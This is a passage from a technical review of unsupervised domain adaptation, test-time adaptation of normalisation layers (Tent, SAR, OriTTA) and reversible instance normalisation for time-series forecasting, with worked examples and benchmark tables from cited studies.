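Lalou and colleagues also tuned every method with deployment labels, which an operator would not have, to measure how much performance drops without them. Averaged over the real datasets, the drop was about 0.4 points for CORAL, 1.8 for linear transport, and nearly 3 for the location-scale map and the more elaborate transport plans. CORAL has almost nothing to tune, but the location-scale map needs a kernel width. On brain signals, where no adaptation scored 0.55, the location-scale map scored 0.58 when tuned with labels and 0.50 without. Deep CORAL gained five points on the 31-class objects when tuned with labels and none without.

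These losses are probably somewhat underestimated, because for each method the team reported the label-free score that gave the highest average deployment accuracy, and identifying that score requires labels.

The label-free scores vary greatly in how well they correlate with true accuracy. The best, circular validation, had a correlation of 0.71. It adapts the model to the deployment data and predicts labels there, then uses those predictions to adapt back and checks whether this recovers the original training labels. Importance-weighted accuracy on the training data had a correlation of 0.56, and three of the other four scores had correlations of 0.06 or below. Even with the best two, a model that scored near 1 could have a true accuracy anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

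This can happen with the vibration sensor. If the sensor has turned but the operator assumes its gain has changed, the stretch and its inverse cancel out. All the training labels then come back correct, so circular validation gives a perfect score to a model that is right half the time.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy for deep methods in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. They trained ten such methods, including DANN, on brain scans and chest X-rays from different sources. In each of seven transfers, they had to pick one network from more than a thousand saved versions. The best versions averaged 90.8% accuracy, while those picked using the best existing label-free score averaged 81.5%. The 9.3-point gap is somewhat inflated because the best versions were chosen on the same images used to measure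 their accuracy.

Xiong and colleagues narrowed the gap to 6.4 points by using several scores to shortlist versions of each method, then picking the version that agreed most with the shortlist's combined predictions. This helps when the methods make different mistakes, but if they all align the wrong classes, the chosen version will be wrong too. The comparison included no affine maps and no unadapted network, so SKADA-Bench remains the main evidence on whether CORAL and linear transport are better than no adaptation.

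## Can a deployed network realign itself on unlabelled inputs?

Computing an affine map requires the mean and spread of the training features, which the user of a model often doesn't have. But many neural networks store these numbers in their normalisation layers, so a deployed network can compare them with the mean and spread of the data it receives and correct the difference, without labels or training records. This is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, which means updating a deployed model using unlabelled inputs.

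### Batch normalisation as an affine map

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer produces many channels, and each channel records how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each position in the picture. A batch normalisation layer rescales every channel separately:

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from each batch, the group of examples that the network processes together, and keeps a running average of both. A deployed network normally uses these averages, so the layer applies a fixed affine map with slope γ/σ and offset β − γμ/σ.

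Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, with γ = 1 and β = 0. A value of 6 gives an output of 1. If haze on the camera lens halves every value, the 6 becomes a 3 and the output drops to 0.25, which to later layers is the signal of a much weaker pattern. The hazy data have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the layer uses this mean and standard deviation instead of the stored ones, the output is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 again.

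Replacing the statistics is moment matching applied to each internal feature, so it also relies on the true values having the same distribution in training and deployment.

### What do new statistics achieve?

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested the replacement on ImageNet-C. This benchmark was made by applying blur, noise, fog and 12 other corruptions, each at five strengths, to 50,000 photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 39.2% of the damaged photographs correctly with its stored statistics and 50.7% with new ones. Its mean corruption error, which divides its errors by those of an older network, fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Every family of networks they tested improved, typically by about 10 points.

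The benchmark suits the method well because the damage changes almost nothing but the measurement. The photographs show the same objects in the same proportions before and after it.

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the mean and standard deviation. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend old and new values:

mean = N/(N + n) × stored mean + n/(N + n) × batch mean

The variance follows the same rule. n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the number of images that the stored value counts for. With N = 16 and a single new image, the mean moves 1/17 of the way toward that image's mean. That still reduced the corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. Without blending, a batch needed about eight images before the new statistics beat the old ones.

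A single image can help re-estimate a normalisation layer's statistics because it supplies a value at every position in the channel, whereas a row of hospital data supplies only one value per feature. If the layer computes its statistics from one patient, without blending in the training statistics, the mean equals that patient's value. Subtracting the mean then leaves zero, so the layer outputs its learned offset, β, for every patient.

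The gains almost disappeared when a batch mixed different shifts. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and strengths together, new statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because a shared mean fits none of the corruptions well. New statistics also made no difference on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs with no systematic shift. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs, the error stayed above 99%. For one large network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, new statistics raised the corruption error from 45.7 to 47.3.

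### When one class dominates the batch

Suppose an internal feature has a mean of +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The training data are balanced, so the overall mean is 0, and the network puts its boundary there. A case is misclassified if it lies more than two standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, so the error rate is about 2%.

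Now a batch arrives in which 90% of the cases are positive. The measurements within each class have not shifted, so the old boundary would still be wrong only 2% of the time. But the batch mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Recentring subtracts 0.8 from every value, which is the same as moving the boundary from 0 to 0.8. That is only 0.4 standard deviations below the positive mean, so 34% of the positives now fall on the wrong side. Almost all the negatives are still classified correctly, but they make up only a tenth of the batch, so the overall error is about 31%.

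A larger batch doesn't help, since 0.8 is the true mean of these data. Rescaling doesn't help either, because it leaves the boundary at the batch mean. Averaging the old and new means would put the boundary at 0.4 and reduce the error to about 10%, but it would correct only half of the shift caused by a sensor fault.

*pFedBBN* (2025) offers a more direct remedy. It keeps a separate mean for each class and averages these means with equal weight, however many cases each class has. Because labels are missing, it uses pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as true. In the example, pseudo-labels from the old boundary give class means of about 1.03 and −0.88. Their average is 0.07, and placing the boundary there gives an error of about 3%. The correction depends on the pseudo-labels being mostly right, which becomes less likely as the shift grows.

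### Tent

The new statistics replace μ and σ but leave γ and β as they were. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjust these as well, by making the network's predictions more confident. They measure confidence by entropy:

H = −(sum over classes of p log p)

where p is the predicted probability of a class. With two classes and logarithms in base 2, a prediction of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.97 and one of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.47. Complete certainty has an entropy of 0.

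For each batch, Tent computes new values of μ and σ in every layer and makes its predictions. It then calculates how a small change in each γ and β would affect the average entropy, and adjusts them slightly to lower it. The next batch uses the updated γ and β. All other weights stay fixed, and γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone. On a similar benchmark with 10 classes of small images, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics and 14.3% with Tent, so new statistics accounted for most of the improvement there.

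### Why can confidence stand in for accuracy?

Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and that stronger corruption raised both entropy and error. The two-class example shows why lowering entropy can help. Suppose the classes are balanced and a sensor fault adds 0.5 to every value, moving the class means to 1.5 and −0.5. The old boundary at 0 is now close to the negative cases and misclassifies 16% of them, for an overall error of 8%. Many other negatives are also close to the boundary, where predictions are uncertain. Moving the boundary to 0.5, in the gap between the classes, leaves fewer uncertain predictions and brings the error back to 2%.

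However, entropy doesn't indicate which class is which. A network that swapped the two labels would be just as confident. Moving the boundary far beyond all the data would give even lower entropy, because the network would assign every case to one class with near certainty. Tent therefore relies on the network starting close enough to a good solution to reach it before a bad one. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the network's error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

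Confidence is also the wrong goal when outcomes are inherently uncertain. The mortality score from the hospital table correctly predicts a 60% risk for patients with low blood pressure and 10% for the others. Doubling the log-odds of every prediction is an easy way to lower the entropy, but it changes the predicted risks to 69% and 1.2%. Accuracy stays the same because no prediction crosses 50%, but the predicted risk for patients with normal pressure is now about an eighth of the true risk.

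Tests on images show the same overconfidence. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On images with one kind of noise, this error tripled as Tent adapted the network. They suggest estimating confidence by slightly changing the mean and standard deviation of an early layer's channels many times and counting how often the prediction stays the same. This reduced calibration error by 13 percentage points on average compared with conventional corrections, without changing the adaptation method.

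Low entropy doesn't identify the most accurate solution either. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on the same blurred images with different random seeds. DeYO is a successor to Tent that selects which inputs to learn from. The five runs ended with nearly identical entropies, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters, push them apart so that they find different solutions, and combine their predictions. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points in their tests.

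### Single inputs, mixed shifts and ordered classes

Early tests of Tent used batches of at least 64 shuffled images, all with the same corruption. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed these conditions one at a time, using ImageNet-C at its highest corruption strength. In one test, images arrived grouped by class. In another, they arrived one at a time, and a third test mixed the 15 corruptions.

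They also tested networks without batch normalisation. Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute the mean and standard deviation within each input, over some or all of its channels, so these values don't depend on the rest of the batch. Such a network has no stored statistics to replace, so Tent can only adjust γ and β. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SAR and SAR² are Niu and colleagues' own methods, which they apply only to networks of this kind.

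| Network | Stream | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | Ordered classes | 18.0 | 2.1 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, batch norm | Single images | 18.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, group norm | Ordered classes | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | Single images | 30.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50, group norm | Mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
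| Vision transformer, layer norm | Ordered classes | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Vision transformer, layer norm | Single images | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| Vision transformer, layer norm | Mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 |

For a network with batch normalisation, the ordered stream is an extreme version of the 90% example. When a whole batch shows one kind of object, subtracting the batch's mean removes much of what distinguishes that object from others. On single images, Tent did no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes.

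The other networks did better, but not reliably. Tent raised the transformer's average accuracy on ordered classes by 17 points, but this average includes a rise from 47.4% to 69.3% on fog and a fall from 6.7% to 1.4% on one type of noise. In the failures, the network collapses, which means it gives every input the same label. Niu and colleagues observed that a few inputs first produce very large updates, then the predictions narrow to one class and the updates shrink to almost nothing. By then the predictions have almost no entropy left to minimise, so further training does not reverse the collapse.

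SAR skips inputs with high entropy, which tend to cause the large updates. It also looks for values of γ and β at which entropy stays low under small changes to them, so that one bad update does less damage. SAR² also keeps a running average of the network's internal features for each predicted class and takes the centre of these averages. An unbiased network should give every class equal probability at that centre, so SAR² penalises confident predictions there.

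### How often does adaptation collapse?

A method that collapses only in some runs can look safe in a short test. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of each of seven methods on foggy images, processed one at a time by a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. A run counted as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5%, and Tent collapsed every time. DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen, more recent methods that also minimise entropy, collapsed in 66%, 33% and 62% of runs. SAR never collapsed, but its average accuracy of 33.2% was no better than the 33.6% that Niu and colleagues measured for the same kind of network without adaptation.

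The seventh method, Hwang and colleagues' own OriTTA, also never collapsed and averaged 59.0%. It relies on the last layer, which turns features into class scores, staying fixed during adaptation. Before deployment, OriTTA computes an ideal position for each class from that layer's weights and from artificial images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence. During deployment, if an input's features already lie near the ideal position for their predicted class, OriTTA moves them a little closer. It also stores one input per class, regularly reclassifies them all, and restores the original network if more than a quarter get the same label.

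Adaptation works less well over longer streams. When Hwang and colleagues ran all 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting the network, OriTTA's average accuracy fell from 49.6% to 40.8%. The best of the other methods, EATA, reached 27.3%, and Tent reached 1.3%. Niu and colleagues report 30.6% for this type of network without adaptation, so every method except OriTTA was less accurate than no adaptation.

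### Balancing the predictions

Other remedies adjust the mix of classes that the network learns from. *BP-TTA* (2026) stores a balanced collection of past inputs and uses it to rebuild each skewed batch before updating. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) changes the pseudo-labels instead. Its method, SCALAR, takes the last 1,024 predictions and alternates between scaling each class's probabilities to the same total and rescaling each prediction to sum to 1, until both conditions hold. For example, if there were only two classes, A and B, and two predictions that gave A probabilities of 90% and 70%, balancing would change these to 66% and 34%. The second input would then be labelled B, which is a mistake if both inputs belong to A.

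Amar and Lindenbaum tested this on a skewed version of ImageNet-C in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied 84% of the images. The benefit depended on how fast the network adapted:

| Speed of adaptation | Error without balancing | Error with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8% | 48.1% |
| Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% |
| Low | 47.5% | 49.1% |

When the network adapted quickly without balancing, it collapsed in two of three runs. Balancing prevented this, but it slightly worsened results when adaptation was slow and already stable. Slow adaptation without balancing worked about as well as fast adaptation with it, and medium-speed adaptation with balancing worked best.

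Forcing equal class shares does more harm when some classes never occur. In a stream with only 50 of the 1,000 classes, slow adaptation with EATA reduced the error from 51.2% in the first pass to 44.2% in the fifth. With balancing towards equal shares, the error fell only to 48.7%, but balancing towards the true shares brought it down to 42.6%. An operator who knows roughly how common each class is should therefore use those shares as the target.

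For mixed streams, *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) separates the inputs into groups and normalises each group with its own statistics. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to forecasting. When the model seems too uncertain, it refreshes the means and standard deviations but skips the update of γ and β. (Normalising each time window by its own statistics is a related idea that needs no learning during deployment.)

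### The cost of computing time

The figures so far assume that the next batch arrives only after the network has finished adapting, but a camera keeps producing images in the meantime. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, timed adaptation methods on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and a fast consumer graphics card. In their strictest test, batches of 64 images arrived as fast as the unadapted network could process them, and any batch the network missed while busy counted as wrong.

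| Method | Time per batch | Batches processed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 41 ms | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97 ms | 41% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 25% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

Computing new statistics adds about 2 ms to the network's ordinary calculation. Tent also works backwards through the network to calculate how each γ and β affects the entropy, which more than doubles the time. CMF, another method of this kind, was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions without time limits, but it lost 211 of 240 tests with them. When batches arrived at a quarter of the maximum speed, the ranking was almost the same as without limits. The delay therefore matters for a system that watches dozens of video streams, but not for a hospital that scores a few patients an hour.

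Sreeram and colleagues also limited each method to one second of extra computing time per corruption, after which it had to stop adapting and continue with what it had learned. Tent reached this limit after about 20 batches, and its accuracy then fell to 0.1% because it had discarded the training statistics and had not yet gathered enough data to replace them. SHOT-IM, which had kept the training statistics, stayed at 32.2%. Stopping adaptation partway is therefore safe only if the network still has usable statistics.

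### Beyond normalisation layers

Current methods can update far more than γ and β, including a model's prompts, small added modules or all of its parameters (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*). The decision-tree ensembles that often do best on tabular data have no normalisation layers to adapt. Most of the evidence above comes from artificially damaged photographs, so we can infer little from it about how well a hospital's risk score would adapt.

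Any model that learns from incoming data can also be harmed by malicious inputs. A saved copy of the original network lets an operator undo bad updates, but the operator has to notice them first, which is difficult without labels.

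## What does normalising each time window achieve?

A time series contains many values of each feature. A model that forecasts electricity demand from last week's readings can therefore normalise them using their own mean and spread, without the batch of inputs that a batch normalisation layer needs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced the usual way of doing this in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (2022). Their method, RevIN, takes a window of recent values x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, computed separately for each feature:

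1. Subtract μ from every value and divide by σ.
2. Multiply by a learned scale γ and add a learned offset β, which are the same for all windows.
3. Pass the result to the forecasting model f.
4. Undo step 2 on the forecast, by subtracting β and dividing by γ.
5. Undo step 1, by multiplying by σ and adding μ.

In one line,

forecast = μ + σ × (f(γ(x − μ)/σ + β) − β)/γ

The windows (10, 12, 14) and (110, 112, 114) have means of 12 and 112, and both have a standard deviation of 2, so step 1 turns both into (−1, 0, 1). If γ = 2 and β = 0.5, step 2 turns both into (−1.5, 0.5, 2.5). A model that has learned to continue a steady rise outputs 4.5, which step 4 turns into 2. Step 5 then gives 16 for the first window and 116 for the second.

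The gain is largest when the second window is unlike anything in training. Suppose the training values had a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary standardisation, which uses these two numbers for every window, would turn 110, 112, 114 into 49, 50, 51. These values are far outside the range of the training data, where a flexible model's output could be almost anything. With RevIN, the model receives an input that appeared many times in training.

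### When the level matters

The two windows become identical inputs, so the model has to give the same forecast for both. Suppose the readings come from a pump whose output can't exceed 114. The first series goes on to 16, but the second stays at 114. In standardised units, the correct forecasts are 2 and 1. If the two cases are equally common, the forecast with the smallest squared error is 1.5, which step 5 turns into 15 and 115. Both are wrong by 1, and more training data would not help. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that saturates in this way to show what the method discards.

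RevIN therefore assumes that shifting or stretching a window shifts or stretches its future in the same way. This is true if a faulty sensor adds 100 to every reading, and 116 is then the right forecast of the sensor's next reading. The assumption may be false if the quantity itself has risen by 100.

Step 5 can restore the level only if the output is in the same units as the input. Kim and colleagues note on their code page, *RevIN*, that the input and output need the same number of features. Blood pressures of 120, 118, 116 and of 70, 68, 66 both normalise to 1, 0, −1. Step 5 can restore the level of a forecast of the next reading, but not of a predicted risk of death, which isn't in units of blood pressure. A mortality score that used RevIN would therefore give a stable patient and one in shock the same risk from these readings, unless it also received the mean and standard deviation as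 features.

### How much does it reduce forecasting error?

Berthelier and colleagues tested RevIN piece by piece on PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. They used data on electricity consumption, solar power and road traffic, along with artificial series made of trends and waves. The test windows came from later dates and from customers or sensors not in the training data. The table gives the mean squared error for the shortest and longest settings, and errors are comparable only within a row. The models in the last column were trained on the error measured before step 5 rather than after it.

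| Data | Values in, values forecast | No normalisation | Ordinary standardisation | RevIN | RevIN, error measured before step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168, 24 | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 168, 24 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 168, 24 | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Electricity | 504, 504 | 60.82 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Solar | 504, 504 | 2.52 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
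| Traffic | 504, 504 | 17.87 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.25 |

Over all 15 settings, RevIN cut the error by an average of 70.63% relative to no normalisation, or 71.29% with the training error measured before step 5. These averages overstate the benefit, because three of the settings use the artificial series, where the reduction was almost 100%. Without them, the average is about 63%. RevIN's 98% reduction on Electricity is also inflated, because the network without normalisation failed to converge.

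Ordinary standardisation is a fairer comparison. RevIN's error was about 25 times smaller on Electricity in the first row, about 40% smaller on Solar, and 12% to 18% larger on Traffic. Electricity customers differ enormously in how much they use, so a single mean and standard deviation suits few of them. (Berthelier and colleagues put the average gain from ordinary standardisation at only 6.97%, but the errors they list imply about 51%. A few very bad runs may explain the difference. For customers and sensors already in the training data, they report 62.32%.)

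The gains were smaller with DLinear, a simple linear forecasting model. RevIN reduced its error by 31% to 41% on average, depending on the test set and on where the error was measured during training.

### The learned layer adds nothing

The average reduction was 70.62% without γ and β and 70.63% with them. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) also leaves them out, citing earlier findings that performance is comparable without them.

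Step 4 exactly undoes step 2, so γ and β cannot represent a constant difference between a window and its future, which Kim and colleagues had hoped the model could learn. For example, if a series rises steadily through 10, 12, 14, its next three values are 16, 18, 20, and their mean is three standard deviations above the window's mean. The forecasting model has to produce this rise itself, whatever γ and β are.

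Berthelier and colleagues tried adding a separate scale and offset at the output. On artificial series with a constant difference between each window and its future, this reduced the error by 15% when training started from the correct values. It did not work on the real data, where the difference varied over time and between users.

The stage at which training measures the error made more difference. Suppose one customer's consumption has a standard deviation of 2 and another's has a standard deviation of 200. In the original units, a forecast that is off by half a standard deviation has a squared error of 1 for the first customer and 10,000 for the second, so the second dominates training. Before step 5, while the forecasts are still normalised, both errors are 0.25. On Electricity, measuring the error before step 5 cut the final error from 0.93 to 0.59, even though the test used the original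 units.

### Why did RevIN do worse on Traffic?

Berthelier and colleagues suggest that RevIN did worse on Traffic because it moved the distributions further apart. They measured this with the energy distance, a form of maximum mean discrepancy whose kernel is minus the distance between two windows. The energy distance between the training period and the later test period rose from 0.32 for the raw data to 0.92 after normalisation by window. The energy distance between different sets of sensors fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

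The distances don't support this explanation. Ordinary standardisation increased them even more, to 1.39 and 4.29, yet it gave better forecasts. Both figures are 4.3 times the raw ones, because dividing all the data by one number changes every distance by the same factor. Part of the rise from 0.32 to 0.92 may likewise come from a change of units. More likely, the Traffic sensors already had similar levels and spreads, so RevIN had little shift to correct but still removed the level from the model's input.

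### Removing only part of the level

Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*, propose a compromise called α-RevIN. It drops γ and β and replaces step 1 with

(x − αμ)/σ^α

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The last step multiplies by σ^α and adds αμ. With α = 1 this is RevIN without the learned layer, and with α = 0 it does nothing. With α = 0.99, the window 10, 12, 14 becomes −0.95, 0.06, 1.07, and 110, 112, 114 becomes −0.44, 0.56, 1.57. Both are still in a familiar range, but the model can now distinguish them, so it could learn that the pump stops at 114.

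Yu and colleagues tested four strengths on nine datasets, using linear models and small neural networks that forecast from 96 past values. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over four forecast lengths. All the data, including those for α = 0, had already gone through ordinary standardisation. The ETT datasets record the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers, and Exchange contains daily exchange rates.

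| Data | α = 0 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 | α = 1 (RevIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.457 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.447 |
| ETTh2 | 0.480 | 0.423 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.401 | 0.412 |
| ETTm2 | 0.308 | 0.357 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| Weather | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.271 |
| Exchange | 0.298 | 0.246 | 0.315 | 0.355 |
| Traffic | 0.520 | 0.481 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| Electricity | 0.193 | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.194 |
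| Solar | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.229 | 0.256 |

Full RevIN was never the best, and on four datasets it was worse than ordinary standardisation alone, though only barely on Electricity. α = 0.95 worked best on Exchange and Solar, which suggests that the level of those series helps predict their future. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences of 0.002 mean little. On ETTm2, α = 0.95 did worse than either extreme, so an operator couldn't guess the best strength without testing.

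These results contradict those of Berthelier and colleagues on two datasets. Here RevIN beat ordinary standardisation on Traffic and lost to it on Solar, but in the earlier table it lost on Traffic and won on Solar. Unfamiliar sensors don't explain the difference, because Berthelier and colleagues found the same ranking for sensors in the training data. But the two teams used different models and window lengths. Yu and colleagues' Solar windows cover only 16 hours, so a window's mean depends on how much of it fell at night. Removing the mean takes away a clue to the time of day, which may be one reason RevIN did worse there. Knowing which dataset is used is not enough to tell whether RevIN will help.

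### Forecasting the level separately

Step 5 gives the forecast the level and spread of the past, which may differ from those of the future. In the steady rise, the past values have a mean of 12 and the next three have a mean of 18. *Dish-TS* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two small networks. One estimates a level and scale for normalising the window, and the other predicts the level and scale of the future values. These predictions replace μ and σ in step 5. Both networks receive the raw window, so they could learn that a series near 114 has stopped rising. An extra term in the training loss pushes the predicted level towards the true mean of the future values.

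*Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting*, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues, presents SAN, a method that divides the window into slices, such as days, and normalises each slice by its own mean and standard deviation. A small network predicts the mean and standard deviation of each future slice. SAN trains this network first, then freezes it while the main model learns to forecast the normalised series, because training both at once would make each depend on the other's errors.

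Other variants change what the model removes or keeps. *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2024) works with the frequencies in a series, because a mean and a variance cannot describe a changing seasonal pattern. *Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) introduces the term "over-stationarization" for the loss of useful information through normalisation, and feeds the removed information back into the part of the transformer that relates different times.

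Fan and colleagues report that Dish-TS improved existing models by an average of 28.6% when forecasting one series and 21.9% when forecasting several. But in a later comparison by Zhang and Xiao (*NoRIN*, 2026), covering six forecasting models, five datasets and three forecast lengths, Dish-TS had a higher average error than no normalisation, and its results varied greatly between random seeds. With one model on the Exchange dataset, its error was 8.39 with a standard deviation of 8.85, compared with an error of 1.17 for RevIN. SAN was about as accurate as RevIN. Its average error was 0.013 lower, but nearly all of that difference came from one setting where RevIN was unstable. Predicting the future level is itself a forecasting problem, and a bad prediction shifts every value in the forecast.

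### Outliers and flat windows

A single extreme value can distort both μ and σ. The window 8, 9, 10, 11, 30 has a mean of 13.6 and a standard deviation of 9.2. Step 1 squeezes the four ordinary values between −0.61 and −0.28, and step 5 turns an error of 0.1 in the model's output into an error of 0.92 in the forecast.

In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. They multiply the MAD by 1.48 to match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. For this window, the median is 10 and the MAD is 1, so an error of 0.1 in the model's output becomes an error of only 0.15.

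When DLinear forecast 96 values on the Electricity dataset, its mean squared error was 13.28 without window normalisation, 104.02 with RevIN and 12.92 with normalisation by the median and MAD. Fu and Yang attribute RevIN's higher error to extreme outliers, because the standard deviation was on average more than 100 million times the MAD. But a ratio that large means the MAD was almost zero in some windows, which happens when at least half of the values are identical. Berthelier and colleagues found long constant stretches in such data, where zeros had replaced missing values, and removed them before training. On their cleaned Electricity data, RevIN reduced DLinear's error in most settings. Flat stretches may therefore have caused much of the failure, and an operator should check for them before using RevIN.

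Normalising with the median and MAD worked best on average in Fu and Yang's tests, but it doesn't help when the level matters. For the longest forecasts on Exchange, the error was 0.35 without window normalisation, 0.84 with RevIN and 0.80 with the median and MAD.

An outlier can also be the first sign of a more volatile period, in which case ignoring it is a mistake. Fu and Yang therefore tried a rule that used RevIN for datasets with frequent abrupt changes and a version of the median method for the others. The rule picked RevIN for Electricity, where the error reached 128, and the rule had the worst average rank of the five methods they compared.

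### What an affine map cannot change

Apart from the frequency-based variant, all these methods apply an affine map to each value, however they choose its scale and offset. Such a map cannot make a lopsided distribution symmetric. Write z = (x − mean)/SD for a value's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Skewness is the average of z³, which is positive when there is a long tail of high values. Kurtosis, the average of z⁴, measures the weight of the tails. If every x becomes ax + b with a positive a, the mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a × SD. Then

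(ax + b − a × mean − b)/(a × SD) = (x − mean)/SD

so every z stays the same, and so do skewness and kurtosis. (A negative a only reverses the sign of the skewness.) The window 8, 9, 10, 11, 30 has a skewness of 1.45 before RevIN and 1.45 after it. The pooled values of many windows can still change shape, because each window gets its own map.

Zhang and Xiao's method, NoRIN, uses a curve instead:

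z = ε + δ × arcsinh((x − median)/MAD)

Arcsinh is nearly linear near zero and grows like a logarithm for large values, so it compresses the tails. It also has an exact inverse, which the last step requires. Subtracting the median of the example window and dividing by the MAD gives −2, −1, 0, 1, 20. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, arcsinh turns these into −1.44, −0.88, 0, 0.88, 3.69, and the skewness falls to 0.85.

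### Why joint training fails

Zhang and Xiao first tried to learn δ and ε together with the forecasting model's weights. They report that the two parameters soon drifted on every dataset to values at which the method behaved like RevIN, but they give no figures for these runs.

Zhang and Xiao give two reasons. Training measures the error in the original units, so the size of the data affects the updates to δ and ε far more than its shape does. The forecasting model can also adjust its weights to compensate for almost any smooth, order-preserving change to its inputs. The error therefore hardly depends on the shape of the curve, and the parameters move towards values that make the rest of the model easiest to train. According to Zhang and Xiao, this is the linear case, where the normalised values vary least.

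This explanation doesn't quite fit the formula. NoRIN takes its curve from a family of distributions described by the statistician Norman Johnson, in which the map approaches a straight line as δ and the divisor grow together. If both were 100, for instance, the value 20 in the example would become 100 × arcsinh(0.2) = 19.9, almost unchanged. But NoRIN fixes the divisor at the MAD, so a larger δ only multiplies the output of arcsinh by a larger number, and the skewness in the example stays at 0.85 for any δ.

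Zhang and Xiao choose δ and ε outside the training process. They start from values fitted to the distribution of the training data, then train the model repeatedly with different values and keep the pair with the lowest validation error. This took 60 to 100 trials for each combination of model, dataset and forecast length.

### Does the curve improve forecasts?

NoRIN had a lower error than RevIN in 83 of the 90 combinations, by an average of 0.056, or 0.042 without the one setting where RevIN was unstable. The gains depended heavily on the model. On ETTh1 with the shortest forecasts, the error of Informer, an older transformer, fell from 0.494 to 0.431, while PatchTST's fell only from 0.394 to 0.390. DLinear barely improved except on the longest Exchange forecasts, where its error fell from 1.16 to 0.93.

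A paired Wilcoxon test gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁴ that a difference this consistent would arise by chance. But the test treats the 90 combinations as independent, and four of the five datasets come from the same collection of transformer recordings.

The comparison also changes several things at once. NoRIN uses the median and MAD where RevIN uses the mean and standard deviation, and it gets dozens of trials to tune δ and ε. Zhang and Xiao varied the two parameters separately only for Informer on ETTh1. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, the error was 0.490, about the same as RevIN's, even though their formula is already nonlinear at this setting. Raising δ to 4 reduced the error to 0.447, and tuning both parameters reduced it to 0.430. If the formula is right, most of the improvement came from rescaling the transformed values, not from the nonlinear transformation itself. Isolating the effect of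 that transformation would require giving RevIN the median, the MAD and the same number of tuning trials, a comparison that Zhang and Xiao do not report.

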